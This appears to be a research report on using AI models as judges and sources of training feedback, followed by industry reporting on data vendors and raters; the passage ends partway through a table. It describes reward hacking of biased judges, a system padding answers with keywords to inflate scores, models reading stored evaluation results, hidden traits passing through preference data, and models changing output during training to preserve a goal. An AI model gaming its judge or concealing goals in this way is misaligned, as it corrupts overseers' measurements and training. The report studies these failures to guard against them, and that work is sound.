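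Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten meaningless answers on a range of AI judges. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" as a correct answer to 53.6% of the problems in a school arithmetic set. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space for 57.7% of the problems in a harder set. Averaged over all ten answers and five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted a meaningless answer 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, OpenAI's o1 6.0%, and the open model Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%.

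Yet Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human judgements on 500 ordinary answers had a kappa of 0.88. Ordinary answers are never just a colon or a blank space. A model in training tries many kinds of answer and repeats whatever earns a reward, so it can find a fault in the judge that a normal comparison with people would miss.

Some obvious defences were unreliable. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised its error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to 95.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's overall error rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger judges weren't safer either. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance.

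Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked well for mathematics, where the judge only has to check whether two answers match. Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answers.

The best fix was further training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge accepted meaningless answers only 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.90. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted meaningless answers 1.1% of the time. But even rare errors matter if a model can learn to exploit them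 during training. The study tested only a few kinds of empty answer, and a model might still learn others that the judge accepts.

### Sending hard cases to people

A lab that sends only the hardest pairs to people can use the judge's confidence to find them. Suppose a judge is confident about 80% of pairs and right about 95% of those, but is right only 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%:

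0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88

If people label the uncertain fifth of pairs and get 80% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 92%, and the lab pays for only a fifth as many human labels.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* uses the same approach but passes JEV's uncertain cases to GPT-6, a stronger model, instead of to people. This is cheaper than hiring raters, but GPT-6 may make some of the same mistakes as JEV. On 100 prompts with four answers each, JEV picked the best answer 73% of the time and GPT-6 75%, so there was little to gain from passing cases to GPT-6 on that task.

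Routing uncertain pairs to people depends on the judge being less confident when it might be wrong, but reasoning first can make a judge overconfident, as it did with Bai and colleagues' judge. A biased judge may also be very confident in its mistakes, and people would never see those pairs. A lab therefore also needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Testing a judge on a hundred items

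Before using a judge at all, a lab can have people label a small sample. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

1. Set aside one rater's labels.
2. For each item, see whether the judge's label or that rater's fits the remaining raters' labels better. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge.
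4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. If the judge's figure is still higher, and a statistical test suggests this isn't luck, the judge beats that rater.
6. Repeat for every rater. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

If the judge does at least as well as an expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%, a 20-point allowance lowers the expert's figure to 65%. The judge then scores higher despite being slightly worse. A lab that wants a judge as good as its experts would need a smaller allowance.

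Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine with some form of prompting. The exception was the dataset comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, the task closest to labelling preference pairs. The models were from 2024, though, and Gemini-3.1 Pro now slightly raises agreement among people on a similar task.

The original test requires the same raters to label all the items. This is awkward for a lab whose vendor spreads a project over hundreds of contractors, and 11 of Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets didn't meet the requirement. Their version can be run without knowing who gave each label. About 100 items were often enough for it too, which would cost $3,000 with three experts labeling each item at $10 a label.

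The researchers could check their test against known correct answers on one dataset, where people sorted small photographs into categories such as cats and lorries. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### Correcting the score

A lab often wants to know how good a model is on average, not whether each verdict is right. It can then keep a biased judge and use a few human labels to measure the bias. The best-known method is called prediction-powered inference:

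corrected score = judge's average on many answers + (people's average − judge's average on a small sample)

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 100,000 answers. People check 500 similar answers and approve 70%, while the judge approves 78% of the same 500. Subtracting that 8-percentage-point difference from 80% gives a corrected score of 72%.

Another method uses the judge's two error rates. If it approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and approves 76% overall, the true share of good answers is:

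(0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two rates in its estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. This matters because a judge may score short factual answers accurately but long ones too highly.

Neither method identifies which of the judge's verdicts were wrong, so a lab can use them to report an accurate test result but not to correct 100,000 preference pairs for training.

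### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference often can't let a lab use very few human labels. If an AI judge is no better than the model it is testing, even the best possible correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, no matter how many AI labels the lab adds.

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A set of human labels combined with unlimited AI labels is worth at most this many times as much as the human labels alone:

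1 / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good. The judge approves 800 of the good answers and rejects the other 100, along with all 100 bad ones. It is right 90% of the time, but half the answers it rejects are good. Here ρ² is about 0.44, and the formula gives 1.8. The lab would need at least 100 human labels and a huge number of AI labels to learn as much as it would from 180 human labels.

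A judge's high rate of agreement with human labels can be misleading when the model it grades is already good. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, and the lab would learn nothing from it. Without human labels to correct it, a judge with 95% agreement could overrate one model by 5 percentage points and underrate another by 5, so the lab could be certain which was better only if their scores differed by more than 10 points. Leading models often differ by less than that.

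The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that verdicts are either right or wrong, and that the correction is unbiased. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge is right no more often than the model being tested. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues also proved that letting the judge express uncertainty doesn't remove the limit for prediction-powered inference. Choosing more carefully which answers people label might help a little, but in their experiments it seldom helped much with leading models.

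In practice, the savings in human labels were usually smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU and a set of chatbot comparisons, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2. Other researchers who used this kind of correction rarely gained the equivalent of more than 50% extra human labels.

The theorem is about measuring a model's quality, so it doesn't limit how useful AI labels can be for training one. It also allows larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A good rubric can make checking easier by giving the judge a list of simple questions to answer. The limit applies equally to crowd workers who are right less often than the model they are testing, so replacing the judge with them wouldn't avoid it.

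## Can training on AI feedback reinforce its own errors?

A judge model's mistake in a test gives the lab a slightly wrong score, but in training the lab's model learns from the mistake and may then write more of the answers that the judge gets wrong. Training on AI feedback can reinforce errors in at least four ways. A model can learn to exploit a flawed scorer, train on data selected by its own preferences, or pick up a bias from a related judge model. Models that train on each other's writing can also lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

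### Rising scores, falling quality

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Training pushes the total up by whatever route works. Reward hacking begins when the bias keeps growing while true quality stalls or falls.

Noise does less harm than bias. Suppose random errors vary as much from answer to answer as true quality does. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average, because half of its lead is luck:

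expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Half the training effort is wasted, but quality still rises with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that ordinary noise of this kind can never make quality fall. Quality did fall in their experiments, so something else must have caused the drop.

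Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI and wanted to avoid the cost of human labels. They had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the raters and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, but the true score peaked and then fell. When the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, the true score followed this curve:

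true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, so it grows as selection becomes more intense. The researchers fitted α and β to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to its starting value when d is 4. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more preference pairs reduced the problem.

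Human feedback doesn't avoid this, since a reward model trained on people's choices is also an imperfect copy of them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in current training with judges and rubrics. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so they planted a bias of known size. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The four features tested were particular words, a blessing, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. They trained a small Qwen model with each bias on two datasets. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to produce the feature that earned the bonus while the first judge's score stalled or fell.

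Training with a biased judge could leave the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a judge biased toward self-praise.

The model tended to start exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature already appeared in good answers. In the instruction-following dataset, answers with the favoured words were about as likely to be good as any others, and hacking began around step 116. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers at first, and hacking began only around step 478.

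Another AI judge may not detect the damage. The self-praising model from the instruction-following dataset fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following. But its score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5, on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the planted preferences.

The planted bonus was large and consistent, which real biases often aren't. In two cases, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Without it, training on the judge's scores improved the model on the main test for each dataset. A flawed judge can therefore still be useful, at least if the lab doesn't train on its scores for too long.

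Cheap AI labels might seem to offer a way out, because more preference pairs make a better reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how slowly this works. If M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the lab lets the model drift from its starting point, the possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

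Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8. If the lab also lets the model drift further, the possible gain rises by only 22% (√(13.8 / 9.2) ≈ 1.22). The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but it assumes that labels are right apart from random noise. If the judge has a consistent bias, training on a million labels can reproduce that bias very accurately.

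### A taste that compounds

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a simple training method called rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or another model ranks them, and the lab trains the model on only the best one. If the model ranks its own answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding training, its own rankings determine what it learns to write next.

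Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and the judge favours long answers over short ones by 3 to 2, whatever their quality. Each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5:

| Round | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.375 | 77% |

After ten rounds, 98% of the answers are long, although the judge's preference has not changed. If the judge is also trained on the results, the share of long answers can rise faster. If its preference grows to 2 to 1 in the second round and 3 to 1 in the third, long answers make up 60%, 75% and 90% of the total after the first three rounds.

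Good qualities compound in the same way. A judge that favours correct answers by 3 to 2 raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 77% in three rounds, which is why labs want such loops. The loops are most dangerous on tasks where the judge can hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because it may then choose mostly by length or tone.

The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the compounding. Under the objective that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the optimal model's odds of giving a long answer are the starting model's odds multiplied once by e^(g/τ), where g is the extra reward for length and τ is the weight of the penalty. If g is 0.4 and τ is 1, the factor is about 1.5, and the share of long answers settles at 60% however long the training lasts. But if the lab uses each round's model as the starting model for the next, each round multiplies the odds again.

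Few experiments have followed such a loop from round to round. In Yuan and colleagues' work, the model's judgements agreed somewhat more with people's after each round, so its biases didn't obviously grow. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested two rounds using a judge with a deliberately odd preference. One copy of a small Qwen model, the student, continued lists of numbers, and another copy was the judge. The researchers told the judge that it loved lions, for example, and scored each list by how much more likely this instruction made the judge to write it. The lists with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair. The researchers trained the student on these pairs, had it write new lists and repeated the process.

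They then asked the student to choose its favourite animal from a list of five, and compared its choices with those of a student trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. When the students only imitated the preferred lists, the gap between them grew in the second round for all three animals tested, by 42% to 65%. With DPO, which trains on both lists in each pair, the gap started out much larger for cats and lions but shrank in the second round for all three animals. Compounding can therefore happen but doesn't always, and it may depend on the training method.

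### How a preference can travel through numbers

The experiment tests whether a model can learn something about lions from choices between two lists of numbers, which should have no bearing on lions. It builds on a surprising result from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*. They had a teacher model with some trait write number sequences or code, then trained a student model on this material. The student picked up the trait even when the researchers filtered the data first.

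Magistrali and colleagues' student learned only which of its own lists the judge preferred and never saw the judge's writing. With DPO, the student trained on the judge's choices gave lions a higher probability than the one trained on the reversed choices did on 96% of the questions. The figure was 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

These labels came from the judge's internal probabilities, with and without the instruction to love an animal. A lab would more often ask a judge which answer is better. When the researchers did this, the effect was weaker and often went in the wrong direction, so the risk from ordinary AI labels may be smaller than their main result suggests.

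Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge model's preference for an animal can also pass to a student model through scores. The students, which had one to two billion parameters, wrote invented syllables or numbers. The judge's score depended on how likely the judge would have been to write the same text. To isolate the effect of the preferred animal, the researchers trained a second student from the same starting point as each student, using a judge that preferred a different animal. They detected the judge's preference in the student in 17 of 48 settings.

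The preference changed the judge's scores slightly. A judge that favored an animal gave higher scores to syllables that shared letters with the animal's name. When the judge scored numbers, the animal affected whether it preferred larger or smaller ones. In two settings, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, which made up a few per cent of the reward's variation, and the transfer disappeared.

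Most effects were changes of less than 7% in the relative probability of two animal names. The animal the student named in its answers changed in only two settings. Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the students had shifted towards the judge's preference in four of twelve settings and away from it in two.

They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. But using an unrelated judge may not be a reliable defence, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs passed a hidden trait to four unrelated models as well as to the model used to select the data. The researchers chose those pairs specifically to carry the trait, so an accidental bias might not transfer as well.

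### Judges that favour their relatives

An AI judge can also overrate a model trained on its output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the copies against each other.

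The researchers measured the bias by comparing two judges' verdicts on the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it (10 / 50). They did the same for Gemini's student and averaged the two results. The table shows the bias for GPT-4o, Gemini and related judges.

| What the judge has to do with the student | Bias |
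|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled the student's preference pairs | 5.2% |

Training on AI labels produced less than a quarter as much bias as training on AI answers. This is evidence that AI feedback is safer than imitation, although the comparison involves only one pair of judges and one small student model. The bias also isn't universal, since GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none when the researchers paired the two models' students.

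The judges seem to have responded to the style of the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because the judges could hardly identify their own students' answers.

This kind of bias distorts test results, and it can also affect training if the lab uses the same judge to choose which version of its model to keep.

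Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%. The pattern held for all nine judges after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

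Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, labs will find it harder to get an independent check from another company's model just as they come to depend more on AI judges. The study found correlations on multiple-choice tests and doesn't establish what causes the similarity.

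Student models don't necessarily inherit their teachers' errors. In the same research, Goel and colleagues used small models as teachers to label training data for larger students. The teachers, which had been trained specifically for the tasks, had an average accuracy of 79.2%. The students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after learning from the teachers' labels. Correct labels would have taken them to 86.3%. The students gained more when they and their teachers made different mistakes, so a lab may benefit from choosing a judge that is unlike the model it is training, even if the judge is weaker.

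### Judges with aims of their own

In the experiments on hidden preferences, the researchers deliberately gave the judge its preference. But models can also develop tendencies that their developers didn't intend. Magistrali and colleagues cite earlier research in which models changed their output during training to preserve a goal.

That isn't evidence that a model would grade other models' work unfairly. But a judge with a goal of its own could give low marks to work that conflicted with that goal, and those marks would look like any others. A lab could check for this by giving the judge identical answers with different descriptions of their purpose. If the scores differed, the judge would be grading the purpose as well as the work.

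### Does AI feedback cause model collapse?

Research on model collapse mostly concerns training on model-written text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare material disappeared first, and the text got worse over the generations.

Rare material can be lost by chance when a model trains on another model's answers. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's answers contains an unusual but correct solution, and a lab trains the next model on a random sample of 100 answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the solution (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If no other training data contains it either, the next model has no example to learn from.

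In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, and the models no longer collapsed. This is probably the more realistic arrangement, because developers can keep their old data, and it makes decline much less likely to be inevitable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left to future work the case where people filter the generated data, as in RLHF.

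Training on AI labels for answers carries a different risk from training on AI-written text. In RLAIF, the model being trained writes the answers, and the judge affects only how often the model writes each kind of answer again, so no other model's prose enters the training data. The model can still lose variety, because training makes some answers more likely at the expense of others.

Kim and Choi saw training on AI feedback reinforce a model's own errors when the judge and the student came from the same base model. The judge's scores almost exactly matched how likely the student already was to write each answer, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00, so training made common answers even more common at the expense of rare ones. Their judge used its own probabilities as the score, so this result was almost unavoidable. A judge that applies a rubric could still reward an unusual answer if it met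 the criteria.

Labs such as Anthropic train on AI text as well as AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that one of their models got worse as they added more synthetic conversations, but they ran only one round of training, so the result doesn't show a decline over generations of models.

Keeping the original data is less useful for feedback than for text, because a lab's old human preference pairs contain answers from earlier models. As the model changes, those pairs cover fewer of its mistakes.

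### Keeping the errors in check

An outside check is the most direct protection, because it doesn't share the judge's biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score from a judge. Because the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, the system had the model open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The researchers had earlier adjusted the judge until its ratings matched people's 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but on the full set of 54 they matched only 51.9% of the time. The researchers recommend fixed checks by ordinary software. Such checks need protection too, since in some early runs the models could read the results of previous evaluations stored in their workspace.

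Many tasks have no automatic check, so a lab also needs fresh human labels. After each round of training, it can ask people to compare the new model's answers with the previous version's. With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ±4.4 percentage points. If the AI judge picks the new version 70% of the time and people pick it 48% of the time, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 a label, the comparisons would cost $500 to $5,000 per round. People also share biases, particularly towards confident answers, so the lab should have them check facts as well as choose between answers.

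An unrelated judge helps most against inherited preferences. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the bias fell from 23.6% to 2.8% when the judge was only distantly related to the model that wrote the training answers. Combining several scorers is less reliable. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier research in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared systematic errors. Labs can also make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins, and describes another method that randomly drops some criteria at each step so the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

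Finally, the lab can stop before the model has learned to exploit the judge. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing drift worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the best true score they could reach for a given amount of drift. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that the safe amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises it by the same small amount.

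The judge's score is a poor guide to when to stop training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training. But the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

They found a better signal that doesn't need another judge. They give the model being trained a rubric and have it write answers, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That probability rises as the model learns what good answers contain. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three leading models gave the answers their highest scores.

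This signal can show when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but not whether the rubric is good. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training. Yet in the medical run, when the panel judged answers without the rubric, it usually rated that final model's answers worse than the original model's.

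## Are labs replacing human raters, and is vendor loss the reason?

Labs use AI feedback despite these risks, but whether it is replacing raters depends partly on whether one counts labels or spending. Suppose a lab buys a million preference labels from raters at $1 each. The next year it gets 100 million labels from a judge model for $50,000 and buys 200,000 from specialists at $10 per label. The number of human labels has fallen by 80%, to 0.2% of the total, but the lab's spending on people has doubled to $2 million. Raters could be laid off while a vendor has record sales, and journalists have found roughly that across the industry since 2025.

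### Layoffs at GlobalLogic and xAI

The most direct sign of replacement comes from GlobalLogic, the contractor that employs people to rate Google's AI. WIRED reported that GlobalLogic cut more than 200 of these raters in 2025. WIRED also saw documents describing the training of a system to rate answers automatically. But a labour dispute was under way too, which may explain some of the cuts, and a plan to automate ratings doesn't show that the system could already replace the raters.

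xAI made a larger cut in September 2025. It laid off at least 500 people from the team that labels data for its chatbot, Grok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*, a Reuters report. They were "generalist AI tutors", and xAI said it would hire ten times as many specialists. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* adds that the company laid off about a third of the team, after skills tests that were supposed to decide people's future roles. The Decoder concludes that AI is gradually taking over cheap mass annotation. That may be right, but it is The Decoder's own interpretation, and xAI's stated plan was to hire different people.

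xAI did start hiring them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes job adverts in March for traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts who could teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing. The company also looked for accountants, scientists and comedians. Then it stopped, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 3 June.

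xAI gave no reason for the hiring pause. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) suggests that the company may be waiting to see what state regulators will demand of Grok, but offers no evidence that this influenced the decision. A reorganisation is at least as plausible. Within a week, xAI had put an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, in charge of Grok's training team, which still included hundreds of experts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026). A hiring pause leaves those people in their jobs, so it isn't good evidence that a model has replaced them.

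### What labs expect to spend

OpenAI once expected its cost of acquiring training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to forecasts obtained by The Information and summarised in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. PC Gamer guesses that OpenAI might be planning to train more on AI-generated data, but says the reason isn't clear.

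This forecast probably dates from 2024. The article puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $4 billion, but OpenAI expected about $13 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Epoch AI's figure for 2024, around $3.7 billion, is much closer. If the article's "this year" was 2024, OpenAI planned to spend less on data before Meta bought into Scale and before the Mercor breach, so neither event can explain the plan.

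The plan may also have changed since, as OpenAI's other forecasts did. In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn through about $8 billion in cash in 2026, but a year later it had raised that forecast to $25 billion, according to The Decoder. "Acquiring training data" could also include licences for published text, in which case a lower total would be weak evidence about raters.

Estimates for the whole industry make an OpenAI data bill of $500 million or less seem unlikely. *Feeding the machine*, a feature published by The Verge in December 2025, cites investors and insiders who thought labs were spending more than $10 billion a year on training data, most of it from about five companies. If those five paid $8 billion of that, they averaged $1.6 billion each. OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other labs, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026),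 an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The $10 billion figure may be too high. Scale reportedly expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025, and Surge had taken in more than $1 billion the year before. By autumn 2025, Mercor had annualized revenue of $500 million and Handshake had $150 million. These add up to less than $4 billion. Smaller vendors and in-house teams may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

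Forecasts for simulated workplaces differ even more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates Anthropic's actual spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of millions a year. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the $1 billion was only under discussion and Wing's estimate covers only some types of environment. Neither figure measures spending on human feedback, since experts may design the tasks while a program or judge model scores the answers.

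### What vendors earn

Vendors' revenues give a better idea of how much labs are buying. Mercor earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information. That implies about $361 million for 2025. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have some of the best judge models available.

Mercor also says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, which is compatible with the claim that roughly 30,000 people are active on its platform. At $50 an hour, $4 million would pay for 80,000 hours of work a day, or about 19 hours a week per person.

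Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training has also grown, reaching nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. This is gross revenue, so it includes what Handshake pays its workers.

Rubrics explain some of the demand. People in the data industry told The Verge that labs order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, and that refining one often takes ten hours or more. At $50 an hour, the labour for 100,000 rubrics would cost:

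100,000 × 10 × $50 = $50 million

Labs are also buying older kinds of data. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, said demand for them was "always increasing" alongside demand for newer kinds.

But Chen sells this data. Foody says that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, and Mercor has estimated that the leading labs have obtained only 2–5% of the data they need. These are sales pitches to customers and investors. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, writes that vendors are "not absolutely crucial" and that customers have at times cut their spending. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who doesn't run a vendor, told The Verge that if the labs were right about where AI is heading, they would need less human data as their models improved, but so far they have been spending more.

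However, human work may be growing more slowly than vendor revenue. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects 46% next year and 56% in 2030. With a 56% margin, at most 44% of revenue could go to contractors, compared with about 67% now. Revenue could double while contractors' total pay rose by about 31% (2 × 0.44 / 0.67 ≈ 1.31).

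A lab that spends more with a vendor may not be buying only human work. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. The company doesn't say how much of that computing goes into customers' data and how much into interviewing applicants or checking contractors' work.

### Chinese labs as buyers

Chinese labs have strong models and can get AI feedback cheaply, but they also buy human data. The estimate that they spend $500 million a year with American vendors covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes had no separate figure for simulated workplaces. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor gets about 2% of its quarterly revenue from Chinese labs, which is about $40 million a year at Mercor's current size, and that AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Together, the two vendors would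 account for less than a fifth of the $500 million.

Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) estimates China's whole budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. This lower figure may cover only the most complex work, whereas the $500 million includes simpler labelling. Both figures are too rough to show whether Chinese labs are buying more human work or less.

Purchasing decisions are better evidence of whether labs are replacing human raters. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛*, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more data from outside companies in 2026, and DeepSeek created jobs for data buyers, while Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, bought little. None of the first four seems to have decided that a judge model made outside data unnecessary.

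But the data the Chinese vendors deliver may not be human work. Huxiu describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The subcontractors labelled the first 5% carefully and padded the rest. Huxiu also reports that vendors have used synthetic data as padding and borrowed experts' names to make it look credible.

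Labs now test each vendor's data by training a model with and without it, and they blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. These labs are also losing vendors, but by choice, sometimes because the vendor was secretly replacing people with AI. A lab that would accept synthetic data could make its own for much less money.

Good expert data can still improve a capable model. Mercor says that specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, and that the model's success rate on a separate test of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor is advertising its own product, and the result doesn't show how much the model would have improved if the same money had been spent on AI-written tasks. But it helps explain why a lab might keep buying expert data.

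### What labs disclose about training

Labs could settle much of this question in their publications, but they rarely report human and AI labels separately. Anthropic, for example, has described using both RLHF data and Claude's own rankings, but not in what proportions.

DeepSeek has disclosed more about coding. According to Kourabi and Patel, it trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. They illustrate the general method with SWE-rebench, a public collection built from 450,000 proposed code changes. A language model works out how to install each project. Software then runs the project's tests before and after the programmer's change, and keeps the task only if the change fixes at least one failing test and breaks none that had passed. About 21,000 tasks remained after this filtering.

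These tests don't require a rater or a judge model. The lab gets them free from programmers who wrote them while fixing their own software, so it doesn't depend on a vendor for these tasks.

According to Kourabi and Patel, labs still relied mostly on people to write rubrics outside coding in January 2026. Some start-ups were trying to have models write them, but the labs concentrated on buying human data. Barber and Denain report that the grading itself is typically automatic, although Project Lily's contractors were still judging ChatGPT's answers in September 2026.

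### Did labs that lost a vendor change more?

If losing a vendor makes labs replace human raters, labs that lost one should have adopted AI feedback sooner or more extensively than other labs, and the change should have come after the loss. There is little public information, but enough for a rough comparison.

| Lab | What happened with its vendor | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to leave Scale, June 2025 | Approached other vendors and bought from Mercor |
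| OpenAI | Phased out Scale, 2025 | Bought from newer vendors and began building its own human data team |
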